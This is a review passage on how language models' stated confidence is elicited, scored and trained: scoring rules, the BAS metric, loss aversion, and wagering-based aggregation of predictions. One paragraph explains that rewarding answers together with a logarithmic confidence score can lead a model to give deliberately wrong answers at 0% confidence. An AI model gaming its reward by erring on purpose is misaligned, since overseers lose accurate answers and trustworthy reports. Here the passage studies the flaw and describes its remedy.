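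*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) notes that it is hard to give a model a credible incentive in a prompt, and hard to justify assuming that the model wants points.

Yamin and colleagues test a model's stated probabilities without assuming anything about how it values outcomes. The model estimates the chance that a patient has a disease and, in a separate conversation, decides what to do. If the estimate contains everything the model used to decide, also knowing the decision shouldn't help predict whether the patient is ill. This holds even if the model is loss-averse. The models' decisions contained some extra information, but only a little for the strongest models. A model that decided at random would pass this test, so they also check that decisions change with the estimates.

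The payoffs in Moon's main experiment removed the reason for loss aversion, but the models weren't responding to the payoffs described to them. They could earn 1 point for a right answer, t points for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer, so they had no losses to avoid. With t at 0.75, adding a line that told models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points.

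Training changes the model to increase its average reward. A lost point cancels a gained one in that average, so the training objective has no loss aversion unless the developers add it.

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) treated confidence as a bet and trained models with the logarithmic scoring rule. A model answered a question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The training rewarded only the rating and kept the answer fixed, so the model couldn't earn more by changing its answer. The researchers also limited the most extreme values, because a wrong answer with a rating of 10 would otherwise have an infinite penalty.

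They trained Llama 3 8B on trivia questions and then tested it on new trivia, medical exam questions and common-sense questions.

| Questions | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | ROC area before | ROC area after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.346 | 0.023 | 0.586 | 0.859 |
| Medical exams | 0.448 | 0.115 | 0.508 | 0.665 |
| Common sense | 0.282 | 0.293 | 0.543 | 0.639 |

The model's accuracy on trivia stayed at 63%, so the improvement was in its ratings. Before training, it rated most of its answers 8 or higher. The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects, and calibration on the common-sense questions didn't improve. The tests covered only models with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

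A separate classifier that read the original model's internal activity had a slightly lower calibration error on trivia (0.019) and an ROC area of 0.817. This suggests that the model already had much of the information and that training taught it to express that information. But training also changes the model being studied, so although the new ratings predict accuracy well, they don't show how confident the original model was or whether it was loss averse.

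Later work trains the answer and the confidence together, which can reward deliberate errors. If the reward is 1 point for a right answer plus the logarithmic score, a model that has a 50% chance of being right and reports 50% averages −0.19 points. It could get 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence. This would score higher on average whenever the model's chance of being right was below about 65%. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the quadratic rule prevents this because its penalty can't exceed 1 point.

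*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani et al., 2025) uses a reward of this kind. With reported confidence r, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − r)² and a wrong one earns −r². A model that reports its true confidence p earns p² on average, so it earns more on average by giving the answer that is more likely to be right. Doubling the chance of winning in the lottery method, when the experimenter draws q at random, and then subtracting 1 gives the same formula.

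Researchers have since applied the quadratic rule in other ways. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies it to the probabilities a model assigns to each confidence rating, and proves that the model does best by putting all its probability on the rating closest to its true chance of being right. *RL-ARC* (2026) has a model rate its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

Training a model to act on payoffs seems harder than training it to report confidence. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain at two values of t, and the model didn't respond consistently to other values. When trained on four values, it answered less often as t rose but still failed a test Moon had set in advance, mainly because its choices often differed from the rule it was trained to follow.

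### Scoring confidence at every threshold

If a model can report its confidence but can't apply a threshold, an evaluator can apply it instead. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026), short for Behavioral Alignment Score, evaluates models this way. The model answers and states a confidence s, and a fixed rule accepts the answer whenever s is at least the threshold t. The scoring is what Kalai and colleagues proposed for stated targets, so an accepted answer that is wrong loses t/(1 − t) points.

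A single t would measure how useful the confidence is for only one penalty, so BAS averages over every t from 0 to 1. An answer given with confidence s then scores s if it is right and s + ln(1 − s) if it is wrong. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.9 and a wrong one −1.4. At 99%, a wrong answer scores −3.6. The expected score is highest when the model reports its true confidence.

The model makes no bet, so loss aversion can't affect whether the rule accepts an answer. Loss aversion could still affect the stated confidence if the prompt described the scoring. A loss-averse model would then lower its stated confidence according to the same formula as under the centred quadratic rule.

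Overconfidence was a much bigger problem for the 12 models tested. All scored above zero on medical exam questions but below zero on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, where rejecting every answer would have scored zero. SimpleQA scores ranged from −0.48 for DeepSeek-R1 to −3.86 for GPT-4o mini.

BAS can also distinguish between models with similar calibration error. Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium had almost the same accuracy and calibration error on SimpleQA, but Llama scored −2.97 and Mistral −1.26. Llama gave more of its wrong answers with confidence close to 100%. The size of such differences depends partly on the highest confidence allowed, since a wrong answer at 100% would score minus infinity.

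Asking for three possible answers with a probability for each raised Llama's score to −0.25. Adjusting Llama's stated confidence to match its accuracy on a separate set of questions raised the score to 0.02, a large improvement but barely better than rejecting every answer. The adjustment mostly stopped the rule from accepting bad answers and could do little to identify good ones.

How well an outside threshold works also depends on the questions used to adjust the confidence. Moon adjusted models' confidence on one set of trivia questions and applied the adjustment to another set. At a t of 0.75, this method did worse than telling the models to answer or abstain.

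### Wagers learned from payouts

Training can also teach models how much to stake. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, propose a system called WALLA that combines several models' predictions and gives more weight to those with larger wagers. Each model gives a probability for every possible answer and stakes an amount w. Its payout is

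w(s − b − cw),

where s is its quadratic score (with higher meaning better), b is a benchmark calculated from the other models' predictions and wagers, and c is a constant. In an older design, the payout was roughly proportional to the stake, so a model that expected to beat the others should have staked as much as possible. The extra charge of cw² makes moderate stakes worthwhile. If a model expects to beat the benchmark by A, its best stake is A/(2c), and if it expects to do worse, it should stake nothing.

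The charge produces graded stakes, but it doesn't remove the effect of loss aversion. Suppose a bettor wagers at even odds and also pays a charge of half the square of the stake. Without loss aversion, the best stake is 2p − 1, where p is the bettor's confidence, so it is 0.5 at 75% confidence. If net losses weigh twice as much as net gains (λ = 2), the best stake at that confidence is only 0.2. Luo and colleagues assume that the bettors are risk neutral, which is reasonable because they train the wagers on payouts.

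The researchers left the language models unchanged and gave each one a small additional network that read the model's internal activity and set its wager. In one test, they used four copies of a medical model to answer questions about research papers and gave the relevant abstract to only one copy. Weighting all four copies equally gave an accuracy of 71.7%, while weighting them by their wagers gave 87.0%. A central system with access to all the models' internal activity reached 87.8%.

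The wagers helped less when four different models answered general knowledge questions. The combined predictions were right 86.8% of the time, compared with 87.2% for the best model alone.

These wagers measure how well a model expects to do relative to the others, rather than its confidence. A model that is 90% sure should stake nothing if it expects the others to do better. In another test, one copy of a model received evidence that often made its forecast more accurate but less certain. Giving more weight to more confident copies made the combined forecast worse than equal weighting did, because the uninformed copies were more confident. The learned wagers correctly gave the informed copy the most weight. An experimenter who interpreted its large wager as high confidence would have been wrong, even though loss aversion did not affect the wager.
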